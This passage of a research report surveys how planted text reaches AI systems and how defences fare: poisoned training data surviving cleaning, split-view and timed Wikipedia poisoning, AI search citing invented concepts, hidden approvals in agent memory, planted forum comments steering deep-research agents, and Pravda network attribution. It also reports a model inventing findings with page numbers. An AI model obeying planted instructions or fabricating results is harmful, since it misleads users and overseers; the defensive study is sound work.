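None of the pipelines removed text for being wrong. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. It catches technical documents full of numbers and symbols, and it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. For the tarpits, page format affected survival more than whether the text made sense. When the team built its own tarpit pages from meaningless text and varied only the format, the share that survived FineWeb ranged from 0% to 92%.

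Cleaning removed little of the code. The pipeline of StarCoder2, a public project for training models on code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of the audited code that it kept, 65.2% was defective, barely less than the 66.5% before cleaning. However, StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the poison to one. The team did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

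### Searching for known errors

An auditor who finds a false statement can search the web for other copies of it. To test whether such searches could trace Poison Fountain's output, Zhang and colleagues extracted names, commands, phrases and version numbers from the 2,000 documents and counted how often each recurred.

Every confirmed defect appeared exactly once. The service generates new material for each request, so a search for "Fort Worth Astros" could at best find the document the phrase came from. The strings that recurred were clean text the service had taken from real sources, such as standard licences, so finding them on another page is not evidence that the page is poisoned.

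Looking for unfamiliar names in general didn't work either. The team compiled a list of names from one half of The Stack and checked the other half against it. This flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as fabricated, only because they were missing from the list.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports a similar problem in document stores. A common way to remove duplicates is to calculate a hash of each document, a short code that changes if even one character does, and delete documents whose hashes match. In the paper's tests, this removed none of the poisoned passages because the language model had worded each one differently.

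The method fails so completely here because any error serves Poison Fountain's unusual purpose, so no error has to appear twice. A scammer, by contrast, needs callers to reach a particular call centre, so the same few phone numbers must appear in many posts. Once a victim has reported a number, a search can find the other posts that contain it. Attackers with more specific goals are more likely to have to repeat some string.

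### Language models as judges

Three people can read 322 documents but not several million. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave six language models the same written criteria and compared their labels with the human ones. The usual measure of such agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

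| Judge | Documents labelled defective | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

The three human annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 with one another. GPT-5.4-mini labeled 64.6% of documents defective, close to the annotators' 68.0%, but it didn't always flag the same documents. It agreed with the annotators on 77% of documents. Two judges labeling at random at those rates would agree on 55%, so 77% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

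The figures for Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. A flag from Kimi-K2 therefore multiplies the odds that a document is defective by a little over 4. The models did better on errors they could check locally, such as a false fact, than on errors that required reading the whole document. All six missed many cases of misused commands and broken logic. None was among the strongest models available by late 2026, so current models may well do better.

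Judges also miss polished falsehoods in ordinary prose, as GPT-4o mini did with nearly all of MIRAGE's documents. According to the 2026 survey of misinformation, one reason is that a model asked for a direct verdict may rely on fluent wording and plausible explanations, which false text can also have. A planted page may also contain instructions to the judge, because the judge reads its task and the page as one stream of text.

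When Parekh and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro 48 papers in batches of eight, it found only four of the 144 planted changes. It also invented others in the same absurd style, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and supplied page numbers and explanations for them. The model had to fetch every paper from a link, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the fetching may have failed without warning. That seems likelier than the study's explanation, that performance collapses with batch size, because the model had found 15 of 21 changes in a batch of seven papers. A simple text search would have exposed the invented findings, since none of the phrases appeared in any of the papers.

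Parekh and colleagues also cite two larger studies from 2025. In one, Son and colleagues tested leading models on 83 published papers with errors that had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported matched the known ones. In the other, by Lovering and colleagues, experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents, and the best model found 64% of them. On review, most of the other passages the models flagged contained mistakes already in the original papers.

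That last result is a problem for anyone looking for planted text, because better judges will also find more errors in honest documents. An error that is common in honest writing is weak evidence of planting, even if the judge is certain it is an error.

### Data voids

All of these checks need something that a false claim can conflict with. A data void is a subject on which little or nothing reliable exists, so a false planted claim about it can pass every check.

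Passing a check is normally some evidence in a text's favour. Its likelihood ratio is

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose a check catches 80% of planted claims on a well-documented subject and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The ratio of the pass rate for planted claims to that for honest ones is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, so a pass cuts the odds that a claim was planted by a factor of about 4.5. In a data void, the check flags no claims, planted or honest, so the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

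Voids are easy to create, because an attacker can invent the subject along with the facts. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Visibility for Local Business* describes how a BBC journalist used his personal site to publish a made-up ranking of the technology journalists best at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The site normally had very few visitors, but it had no competition on this question.

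### The invented-concept experiment

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, using ten AI search platforms, four mainly for the English-language web and six for the Chinese. They wrote articles on three subjects and published each on nine sites that the platforms often cite. The subjects were an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an already widely discussed topic. Each article contained markers, distinctive phrases or figures that were absent from the platforms' answers beforehand, so a marker in a later answer showed that the text had come from the planted articles.

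The team queried the platforms every day for a week. The last two columns of the table count only answers from the day a platform first cited the articles.

| Subject | Platforms that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Chatbots did not always repeat the claims of the pages they cited. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, repeated one in 66% of its answers. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

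The success of the original concept was not a fluke. Liu and colleagues ran a second test on ten more invented subjects, ranging from foods and places to abstract ideas. They published just three posts on each, and nine of the ten subjects reached at least one platform. On average, a subject reached about five. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained a marker. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that topics other than the original concept mostly failed, which is a fair description of the product and the opinion but not of these ten subjects.

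The invented product is the exception, since nothing existed to contradict claims about it either. The likely reason is that the team asked which product would suit a purpose or which one to buy, and many established pages about real products answer such questions. Whether there is a data void depends on the question as well as the name. Liu and colleagues caution that the three subjects differed in several ways at once, so their experiment can't isolate the cause.

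When there were no facts to compare, where the text appeared made a large difference. The team wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure places and put one of each pair on a site that the platforms often cited and the other on a site that they seldom or never cited. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first every time. It took 20 posts on the most successful of the other sites before any platform cited one, and a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week even after 40 posts.

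After the eleventh day, the team deleted all the articles, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

Marketing firms already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the firm had put 13 posts on five sites, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. This single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

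Declining to answer whenever it finds no established source could protect a search system from planted text, but would also prevent it from answering questions about a newly described beetle or a company that opened last week, because the first genuine pages about a new thing also lack established sources.

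## Records of origin: dates, edit histories, signatures and trusted lists

Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who published it and when, and how it has changed since. Readers can use it without knowing the subject, so it can help even in a data void. A page about a newly described beetle, for example, may contain nothing that a reader can check against other sources, but it still has a publisher and a publication date. The value of provenance depends mostly on who controls the record.

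### Who keeps the record

The publisher controls the byline, the stated date and the name of the outlet, so they are claims like any other in the text. The Russian operation described earlier named its sites "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", and anyone can put a 2016 date on a new page.

Other records belong to organisations with no stake in the page. Common Crawl records when it fetched each page, and the Internet Archive keeps dated copies. Domain registries publish each domain's registration date. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, with the time and account for each edit. An attacker can't backdate any of these records without help from inside the organisation that holds them.

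Archive and registration records are limited evidence of a page's age. A crawl from March 2024 shows that a page existed by then, but the page may be older. The lack of an archived copy is weak evidence that a page is new, because archives miss many small sites. Registration dates can make a site look newer or older than it is. A newspaper that moves to a new domain looks new, while an attacker who buys an expiring domain at auction may keep its original registration date.

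Outside records are most useful when they contradict the publisher's claims, as when a page dated 2016 is on a domain first registered in 2025. An honest blog can show the same mismatch if it moved to a new domain and kept the dates of its old posts. If 10% of planted pages and 1% of honest ones have such a mismatch, the likelihood ratio is 10. Finding one would then raise prior odds of 1:10,000 that a page was planted to only 1:1,000. An attacker can also avoid the mismatch by giving the true date.

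### Lapsed addresses and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between when a record is made and when it is used. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer downloaded the images again and got whatever the addresses served by then, even if it differed from what the curator had seen. If the owner of an address let it lapse, an attacker could buy it and serve something else. The $60 estimate for LAION-400M in the first section is for this attack.

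Their second attack targeted Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a snapshot. The snapshot program copied articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach an article and edit that article just before. Volunteers might remove the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else stopped the edits.

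The first attack is easy to counter if curators publish a hash of each file next to its address and developers reject any download whose hash doesn't match. Several of the affected datasets have since added hashes, and a widely used download program now has an option to check them. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. For Wikipedia, the paper proposed visiting the articles in random order, or delaying the snapshot of recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them.

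Text collections such as FineWeb and Dolma are less exposed to the first attack because they distribute the text itself, so someone who later buys a web address can't alter existing copies. But hashes don't protect live search, where the new owner of an address decides what visitors see.

### How a signed record works

A digital signature binds a text to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software calculates the signature from the private key and a hash of the text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. As far as anyone knows, nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key. To connect the key to a name, the signer needs a certificate from a third party confirming who holds the key.

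The most developed standard for signing published material is Content Credentials, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). To build a record, software first writes assertions, which are statements about the content, such as that somebody created or edited it (C2PA, 2025). One assertion must be a hash that ties the record to this exact content. The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it. It can also get a timestamp from an outside service, which proves that the content existed by then and keeps the record valid after the signing certificate expires.

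To check a text, a reader's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. If somebody has changed even a comma, the hashes don't match. An editor who makes a legitimate change can add a new record that contains the old one as an "ingredient", so the history stays visible.

A valid record proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this text and, if it has a time stamp, that they signed it by a certain time. It does not prove that the text is true. C2PA states that the records don't establish whether the provenance data is "true" either, since the signer chooses what to assert. A marketing firm could sign its planted product reviews and pass every check. The C2PA glossary describes the trust list as covering issuers that certify hardware and software signers, so a valid record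 may identify the program that signed an article rather than the newspaper that published it.

A missing record barely raises the probability that a page was planted, because signing is voluntary and anyone can delete the record. Suppose 1% of honest pages carry a valid signature from a known publisher and no planted pages do. A planted page is then only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as likely to be unsigned as an honest one. A valid signature is excellent evidence that a page is honest, but few pages have one.

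### Signing text

Signing a photograph is simpler than signing text because an image file has room for extra data that plain text lacks. C2PA added plain text documents in version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025. Version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a record, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a free library from Encypher, which helped write the text rules. One way is to put the record, or a link to it, in a web page's head, which browsers don't display. Another is to put it in a comment in source code and similar files.

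For plain text, the record consists of invisible characters at the end of the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, which normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte of the record. Copying the whole text also copies the record.

Unicode specialists dislike the use of invisible characters to embed metadata in plain text. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules for them. They added that the committee's advisers had warned against using invisible characters this way because they can disrupt searching and other processing. The documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library, describes the method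 as one to use only where no other is feasible.

In practice, AI systems tend to lose a text's signature before they can use it. In a training pipeline, text extraction probably removes a signature record stored in the page's HTML head. A RAG system cuts documents into passages, and no passage matches the hash of the whole document. Developers would have to check the signature before extracting or splitting the text, and store the result with every passage. They would also need to know what the signature covers, because a newspaper that signs a whole page, including the readers' comments, is signing words that strangers wrote.

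### A hash list of approved documents

A company that chooses its own documents can check them without publishers' signatures. A reviewer adds the hash of each approved document to a list. Before using a document, the system recalculates its hash and excludes the document if the hash isn't on the list. A match proves that the file is identical to the one the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer was right or that the document is still current. A missing match doesn't suggest that anybody planted the file.

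In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested such a list on official UK building safety guidance. This guidance suits the test because it gives exact figures, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and a wrong figure is easy to recognise. LightRAG is an open-source system that retrieves passages and also consults a network of facts, as GraphRAG does.

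For each of 72 questions, the attack planted five passages arguing that some other requirement applied. It succeeded if an answer gave the attacker's figure and left out the correct one. The thesis compared three defences. The first ranked the retrieved passages and heavily penalised any that did not trace back to the hash list. The second compared the network of facts with a table of known figures. The third checked whether each sentence of an answer followed from the evidence it cited. The system answered every question three times, giving 216 answers per row of the table.

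| Defence | Attack succeeded | System declined to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Ranking with the hash list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Check of the network of facts | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Check of the finished answer | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

The hash list was the only defence that made the system more useful under attack. Using all three defences brought the attack's success to zero, but mainly by making the system decline most questions. The answer check also reduced correct answers on unattacked questions from 89.7% to 15.4%.

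In one run with all three defences on, the search found about 55 planted passages per question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from a planted document. Three reworded versions of the attack did no better. A hash list has this advantage over the detectors in earlier sections because its results don't depend on how well a passage is written.

With only the hash list on, the attack still succeeded in five of the 216 answers, none of which cited a planted passage. To find out how the false claims got in, Yingyan He captured everything the model received for two such questions in a later run, three times each. All six captures contained the false claim, in the descriptions attached to the network of facts. LightRAG writes these descriptions when it indexes documents, often merging several sources, and keeps no record of which document each statement came from. The hash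 list blocked the passages only when a question was asked, after LightRAG had already summarised them.

A test with a genuine document confirmed the leak. In the thesis, the researcher added a 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and asked the system 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment, 17 when the amendment was indexed but missing from the hash list, and 16 when it was on the list. Although the list had blocked every passage, the amendment's wording reached the model through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where the researcher could trace it.

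The obvious fix, which Yingyan He recommends, is to apply the hash list before indexing. That would close the second channel, but it would also bring back a drawback that the leak had hidden. Until somebody approved the amendment, the system would answer about three of those 20 questions correctly instead of 17.

The thesis also shows how persuasive an unchecked date can be. In three undefended cases, a fabricated notice announced that a 2026 amendment had replaced an existing requirement, and all 18 answers repeated the claim. Many also gave the old figure, so they counted as correct, although a builder who followed them would have used the false figure.

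### When copies add no authority

A hash list either admits a document or excludes it. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a less rigid system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and remember what they read. They worried that an agent might read a claim on a web page, store it, and weeks later treat the claim as a decision its user had made.

In their example, Alice asks her agent to summarise a review of password managers. A hidden line on the page states that her team has approved LockNest. Three weeks later she asks which password manager the team should adopt, and the agent recommends LockNest because of an approval she never gave.

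SAFE-Mem gives each stored claim two ratings on the same scale: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission, from weakest to strongest. The first rating, its kind, reflects what the claim would commit somebody to if the agent accepted it. The second, its authority, depends on the channel through which the claim arrived. Alice's own messages can carry any authority up to permission, but a web page never gets more than description, whatever is written on it. The agent may use the claim only up to

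effective level = min(kind, authority).

The hidden line is worded as a permission, but it came from a web page, so it counts only as description. The agent can use it to answer "What did that review say?" but not to choose a product for the team.

The formula doesn't include the number of copies, so a claim repeated on a thousand pages still has only the authority of a description. Alice can raise that authority by explicitly asking the agent to remember the claim, but no web page can. Copies do matter to defences that trust whatever most sources agree on, because an attacker can supply the majority. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare the two approaches on attacks that repeated a claim in different words. Attacks got past A-MemGuard, a consensus-based defence, 36.0% of the time with three copies and 68.1% with five. For SAFE-Mem, the figures were 5.8% and 7.5%. The three-copy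 and five-copy cases were different attacks, so the number of copies may not explain the whole rise.

In the full test of 2,999 attacks, SAFE-Mem reduced the attacks' success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o mini. The researchers also rewrote every attack to target the system's own rules, for example by signing the page with the user's name. This raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points on the three models they tried.

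Excluding everything from outside sources worked about as well against attacks but was much less useful, because much of what people want an agent to remember reaches it alongside a document or a web page. A defence that did this held attacks to 2.7% with GPT-5.6-terra, but the agent recalled only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 75.9% with no defence and 86.3% with SAFE-Mem.

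SAFE-Mem does not address a large part of the planted-text problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A false claim about the world can mislead without appearing to come from a trusted source. If a planted page falsely describes a kettle as the safest on the market, the agent can still repeat the claim and attribute it to the page, and a user may well believe it.

### Thirteen words on a trusted page

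Lists of trusted sites assume that whoever runs a site controls what appears on it. The airline scammers in the first section disproved this by posting on government and university sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how well the approach works when an attacker adds a comment to a page that AI systems already use.

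Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. Nobody can predict exactly what they will search for, but an attacker may still be able to target them, because the same pages kept turning up when the team gave three open-source agents 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a good brunch. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses were on eight platforms where anyone can post, most often Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a pair of products.

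For each topic, the team chose the user-written page that came up most often and wrote a recommendation of about 13 words for an invented product or business. Their software intercepted the agents' search results and added the recommendation to the extract shown for that page, which was normally about 25 words long. The team never posted the text online. In one case, they added a sentence about a made-up restaurant called Sol Azteca to the extract from an Austin food forum. This led an agent to describe the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cite the forum.

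| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the page | Reports that mentioned the invented name | Mentions when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last column is the second divided by the first. The study is best known for these figures, 38% to 51%, but the overall rates, 22% to 37%, better describe an attacker's chances. The invented name never appeared in a report when the search didn't return the altered page. Altering the three most common pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%.

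The attack's success varied widely by subject. When the page was returned, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. For dietary supplements, few user-written pages came up repeatedly, so the attack had hardly any places to plant text.

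The test favours the attacker in assuming that the search engine will choose the new comment for its 25-word extract, when a real thread may contain hundreds of others. A second experiment removes this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted words made up at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but the name appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when a thread was returned, and in 18% to 31% of all reports.

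All three agents used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, and a stronger one might be harder to fool. The team didn't measure how long such comments would last before a moderator removed them. They also couldn't test the attack on commercial systems without planting text on the live web, but they did count those systems' citations. Of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% pointed to the eight platforms, compared with three of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's system.

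After an early version of the paper attracted attention, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements reported similar real attacks and changed their rules. The team then tested 460 questions adapted from such communities, planting a recommendation for a nonexistent compound. The altered result appeared for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports mentioned the compound.

### Three defences against planted comments

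Zhang and colleagues first tried blocking the eight platforms, which stops any attack that depends on them. In a test on one agent, Co-STORM, the average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent ran no extra searches to make up the difference. The reports' average grade, given by a model on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. This is a tiny drop, though the paper's abstract describes it as degraded quality. The researchers argue that the grades mostly reflect how well a report is written and would not reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The blocklist also leaves out smaller forums and the comment sections under ordinary articles.

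The team next considered filters on the retrieved text. Perplexity and two similar scores failed because the planted comments were more fluent than the real ones. A language model could instead judge each extract, but the team calculated only how many extra calls this would require. Judging the user-written pages would add 7% to 11% to an agent's calls to its language model, and judging every page would add 33% to 61%. It is still unknown how many planted comments a good judge would catch.

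The last defence examined the finished report, since planted text might make it noticeably different from a clean one. The team compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical meaning. The average scores were 0.86 to 0.89. Pairs of clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80, so the poisoned reports didn't stand out.

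That comparison unfairly favours the attacker, because two reports on the same question naturally resemble each other more than reports on different questions do. Two clean runs of the same question would have made a fairer baseline. The defence's bigger practical problem is that a defender who had a clean report for comparison could use that report instead.

None of the three defences used information about who posted the comment or when. The thread may be six years old and popular, but the comment was posted yesterday, perhaps from an account with no history. A system could record each comment's date and author, much as SAFE-Mem records a channel for each sentence, and give new comments less weight. Attackers would presumably respond by buying old accounts or waiting. Honest new comments would also lose weight, including a warning that a recommended restaurant has closed.

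A detailed record also helps only if somebody looks at it. Zhang and colleagues mention the Zhemao hoaxes, in which one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. The edit histories were public throughout, but the hoaxes went undiscovered for more than a decade.

### The cost of strict lists

Nearly all the pages that a list of approved sources excludes are honest. Suppose a list covers 5% of the honest pages on the web and no planted ones. If 100 of a million pages are planted, filtering by the list removes all 100 and about 950,000 honest pages. A page's absence from the list therefore raises the odds that it is planted by only about 5%.

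Publishers without a reputation bear most of the loss. A new local paper has no record of accuracy, and a hobbyist with the best site on a rare orchid may never hear that a list exists. Signatures could help small publishers if ordinary publishing software created them automatically, since the software's makers handle the demanding part of C2PA's approval process, but someone would still need to recognise the publishers' names.

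Signing is harder for anonymous writers. A nurse who anonymously reports unsafe conditions at a hospital can't sign with a certificate in her own name. She could sign all her posts with the same unnamed key, which would let readers confirm that one person wrote them and judge her by the earlier ones. But a key without a certificate from an approved issuer wouldn't pass C2PA's trust check, and readers of her first post would have no earlier ones to judge her by.

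One compromise is to keep unlisted sources but label them as less reliable. The evidence is mixed. According to Yingyan He, such labels reduced the success of the GraphRAG attack described earlier from 89.2% to 45.7%. Li and colleagues tested what happened when claims that lacked the required authority were shown to the model, labelled as mere descriptions, rather than withheld. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with the older GPT-4o mini. Labels therefore seem to work better with stronger models, but withholding was safer in both tests.

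A trusted list used for only a few kinds of question excludes far fewer useful sources than one used for many. For an airline's telephone number, a search system could accept only the airline's own site, which would have blocked the fake support pages without excluding any source a traveller needs. The same rule would work for a drug's official dosage or a building regulation, where one organisation is responsible for the answer. It would not work for finding out which restaurants people in Austin like, because the people who know are mostly strangers on a forum.

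## Links between publishers: shared hosting, timing and repeated material

Records of origin usually cover one page or site, but people who plant text often run several sites, because a claim looks better supported when five outlets carry it. Sites under one management tend to share a server, a designer or a supplier of articles. Disinformation researchers use these shared features to show that seemingly separate publishers are linked. The method works in any language, however well the articles are written and whether or not they are true.

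### What each link proves

Researchers mostly look for six kinds of link. Each has an innocent explanation that they must rule out.

| Shared feature | What a match suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, the number that identifies a server | One customer rents the server | A cheap web host puts thousands of unrelated sites on one address |
| Registration date and registrar | One person bought the domains together | Many people register domains with the same few companies every day |
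| Tracking code, an account number that a visitor-counting or advertising service puts in the page | One account holder gets the statistics or the money | A web designer used one account for all clients, or an imitator copied another site's code |
| Page template | One developer built the sites | Thousands of sites use the same ready-made design |
| Posting times | One person or program controls the posts | Everyone reacts to the same news |
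| Repeated articles | One supplier provides the texts | A news agency sells its reports to many outlets |

A shared feature is stronger evidence of a link when fewer unrelated sites have it. If an IP address hosts only five sites and all five publish the same war news, coincidence is unlikely. If it hosts 2,000 sites and five belong to an operation, a site picked at random from that address has a 0.25% chance of being one of them.

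The weight of a shared registration date also depends on how the investigator found the sites. Suppose the investigator picks five sites because they look alike, then checks their registration dates. If the owners were unconnected and equally likely to register on any day of a given year, the chance that the other four dates would match the first is (1/365)⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion. But people register tens of thousands of domains on an ordinary day, so an investigator who starts from a list of one day's registrations will always find five with the same date.

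Several matches can have a single innocent cause. A web designer who builds sites for five bakeries may register the domains in one afternoon, host the sites on one server, reuse a template and count visitors through one account. Technical links can show that one person or firm set up a group of sites, but not who decides what the sites publish. Common management, like a shared writing style, is suspicious only if the operators pretend the sites are separate.

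### How VIGINUM connected the Pravda sites

In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that it called Portal Kombat. Most researchers now call it the Pravda network, because the sites' names contain the Russian word for truth. VIGINUM (2024) described five sites aimed at readers in France, the German-speaking countries, Poland, Spain, and Britain and the United States. All five domains were registered on 24 June 2023. The sites shared an IP address on a server in Russia, as well as page code, design, sections and links to other websites.

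The sites' names alone suggested a connection, because each combined "pravda" with a language code. But a name is weak proof, since anyone can register a similar one. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that the network is unconnected to the Russian media outlets of the same name. The shared server and page code are much stronger evidence, because an imitator could copy the code but would have no obvious way to get access to the server.

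The technical evidence also led to TigerWeb, a web developer in Crimea that VIGINUM (2024) described in a second report that month. The company's main services include raising sites in Google's and Yandex's search results. A company logo and a Gmail address were no longer visible by then, but some of the network's older sites still carried articles promoting TigerWeb's services. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, VIGINUM concluded that TigerWeb played a central role in creating and running the sites. It also found strong technical similarities to Inforos, a network that the European Union has sanctioned and that the United States believes Russian military intelligence runs.

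These findings aren't equally strong. The evidence about TigerWeb shows who built and administered the sites, but not who paid for them, because a web developer normally works for clients. Similar code in two networks could mean that the same party controls both, or only that both hired the same contractor.

The text alone would have revealed much less. A French reader of one article would have seen a slanted but ordinary news item. A reader who compared the five sites would have noticed that they took similar positions on the war, but unconnected sympathisers do that too. Because the sites only repost videos and translate other outlets' articles, a search for matching text would have led to those outlets, not to TigerWeb.

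The number of articles was more revealing. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the five sites published more than 150,000 articles between 23 June and 19 September 2023, or about 340 per site per day. At that rate, each site published an article about every four minutes around the clock. A large news agency might publish as much, but a site with no reporters could do so only by automation.

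Once researchers have identified a network's domains, a search system can exclude all of its pages without analyzing their text. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, publishes and periodically updates a spreadsheet of every Pravda domain and subdomain it knows of. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* presents a public dashboard that tracks what the sites publish. Such lists go out of date as the operators add domains, but they avoid the false alarms of a text detector for the sites they cover.

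### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Researchers can also use a list of domains to count a network's pages in an archive. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported a search of Common Crawl's index for the English-language Pravda domain. DFRLab found 37 archived articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025.

One reason for the growth is that the site is easy to copy. Its sitemap, a file that lists its pages for web crawlers, lets them find every article without following links. The number of pages in the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive.

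The page count doesn't justify DFRLab's near-certainty that this concentration of propaganda will skew the answers of future models. A single release of Common Crawl holds about 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one release, and cleaning would remove many of them. In the training experiment by Graf and colleagues, planted text that made up only 0.001% of the tokens shifted a model's preferences, but all of it promoted one simple comparison at a time, whereas the Pravda articles cover thousands of subjects. The effect might still be large on a narrow subject with little other text, particularly in languages with less training data.

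The audit could not test whether any model had learned Pravda's articles. DFRLab tested for this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without instruction tuning, by entering the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether the model continued with the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so the researchers tested it with other propaganda instead.

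The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But the model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that site. Neither result is conclusive, because the RT article may also have been on many other sites, and a model can train on a page without being able to reproduce it.

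DFRLab also looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most of its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites' press releases didn't depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one almost exactly. That release also went out through PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so the model may have learned it from there.

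### The dispute over Pravda's effect on chatbots

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published that October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the figure at 5%. They argued that the few failures came from data voids rather than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to change language models' output.

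Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They ran four separate sessions per chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Five questions, including whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, came from NewsGuard's report. Five closely followed obscure stories found only on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

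Only 21 answers confirmed a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the question.

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| From NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Closely following obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
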